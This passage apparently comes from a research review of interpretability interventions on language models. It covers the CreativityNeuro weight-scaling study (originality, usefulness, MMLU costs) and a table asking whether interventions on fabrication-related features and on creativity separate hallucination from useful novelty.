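4. It multiplies the remaining weights by 1 + α. With α at 0.5, a weight of 0.2 becomes 0.3.

Schapiro and colleagues applied CreativityNeuro to six models with between 3 billion and 14 billion parameters. In the first test, the models had to list ten nouns as different in meaning as possible, and a program measured the distances between them. Each unmodified model's ten most frequent words made up about a quarter of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent in all three model families. CreativityNeuro reduced the share of the top ten words by 10 percentage points and raised scores by up to 14 percentile points on a scale of human results.

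In two longer tasks, 720 people rated new uses for everyday objects and ideas for game-show challenges, without knowing which version of a model had written them. The researchers compared the results with activation steering, using a direction that they had calculated from the models' best and worst lists of nouns:

| | CreativityNeuro | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|
| Average human percentile, unrelated nouns | 94.1 | 93.9 |
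| Originality, uses for objects | +0.36 standard deviations | No reliable gain |
| Originality, game-show challenges | +0.40 standard deviations | No reliable gain |
| Similarity between a model's answers, uses | −2.4% | −6.6% |
| Similarity between a model's answers, challenges | −5.5% | −3.0% |

Activation steering produced more varied proposed uses than CreativityNeuro did, but raters did not reliably find them more original. Uses can therefore be more varied without being more original, which is a reason to distrust studies that measure only variety.

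CreativityNeuro made the models' suggested uses for objects more original, but raters found them less useful than the unmodified models' suggestions. One idea, to hollow out a book, glue in strips of wood and play it as a marimba, scored well above average for originality and below average for usefulness. Originality and usefulness were already negatively correlated (−0.49) in the unmodified models' answers. The overall combination of originality, surprise and usefulness was 15% higher with CreativityNeuro, but the difference could have been due to chance. Schapiro and colleagues have therefore shown an increase in novelty but not clearly in useful novelty.

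Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell by an average of 3.1 percentage points. The researchers then tried to protect factual ability by leaving unchanged any weights that were important for 20 sample MMLU questions. This roughly halved the number of weights they changed and slightly improved the word-distance scores, but accuracy fell by a further 0.7 points. They conclude that divergent thinking and factual reasoning are not separable in the weights.

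That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The researchers chose the settings that gave the best word-distance scores, rather than those that best balanced these scores with accuracy, and they did not test whether changing a similar number of random weights would do as much damage. They acknowledge that their way of scoring importance may have caused the overlap. An earlier method of the same kind improved mathematics scores without lowering MMLU accuracy, so amplifying weights does not always reduce accuracy. But this shows only that mathematics is easier to isolate by this method than divergent thinking.

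MMLU is also a poor measure of fabrication. A model that picks the wrong option has made an error, but it has not invented anything, and the test gives no credit for declining to answer. To measure fabrication, the researchers could have asked the modified models about Michael Batkin, or asked them to list papers by an obscure author.

The layers where these effects appear don't settle whether fabrication and useful novelty share machinery either. On the word test, applying the changes to roughly the last half of the layers was enough for the full gain. Banerjee and colleagues' probes for unusual programs worked best on early layers, and Ferrando and colleagues' features for names were clearest in the middle layers. But these studies used different models and tasks, and even a single layer can contain many separate features.

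### Is there a double dissociation?

The table lists what these interventions did to fabrication and useful novelty. A blank cell means that the researchers did not measure that outcome.

| Intervention | Fabrication | Useful novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Activating Haiku's known-answer features (Lindsey and colleagues) | Rises for an unknown name | |
| Inhibiting Haiku's known-answer features (Lindsey and colleagues) | Falls in the Karpathy example | |
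| Adding Gemma's unknown-name feature (Ferrando and colleagues) | Falls, because the model declines almost everything | |
| Deleting Gemma's unknown-name feature (Ferrando and colleagues) | Probably rises, since refusals fall sharply | |
| Amplifying H-Neurons (Gao and colleagues) | Acceptance of false premises generally rises | |
| Switching off H-Neurons (Cavus and colleagues; Vaddi and Vaddi) | Slightly lower accuracy in one study, no reliable change in the other | |
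| Scaling creative weights (Schapiro and colleagues) | | Originality rises, usefulness falls |
| Steering towards unrelated nouns (Schapiro and colleagues) | | More varied words, no reliable gain in originality on longer tasks |

No row has an entry in both columns, so these studies do not establish even a single dissociation. Yu and colleagues' HARPO training both reduced unsupported content and improved creative writing, but training alters the whole model at once, so it can't show which components are responsible.

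Researchers could fill some of the blank cells with existing tools. For example, they could add just enough of Gemma's unknown-name feature to reduce false answers about unknown names while the model still answers questions about LeBron James. They could then ask the modified model for a short story and for new uses for a brick. If it fabricated less and its ideas stayed as original and useful, that would be the single dissociation expected from a shared generator with a separate check. A double dissociation, which would favour separate generators, would also require an intervention that made the ideas worse without changing the fabrication rate.
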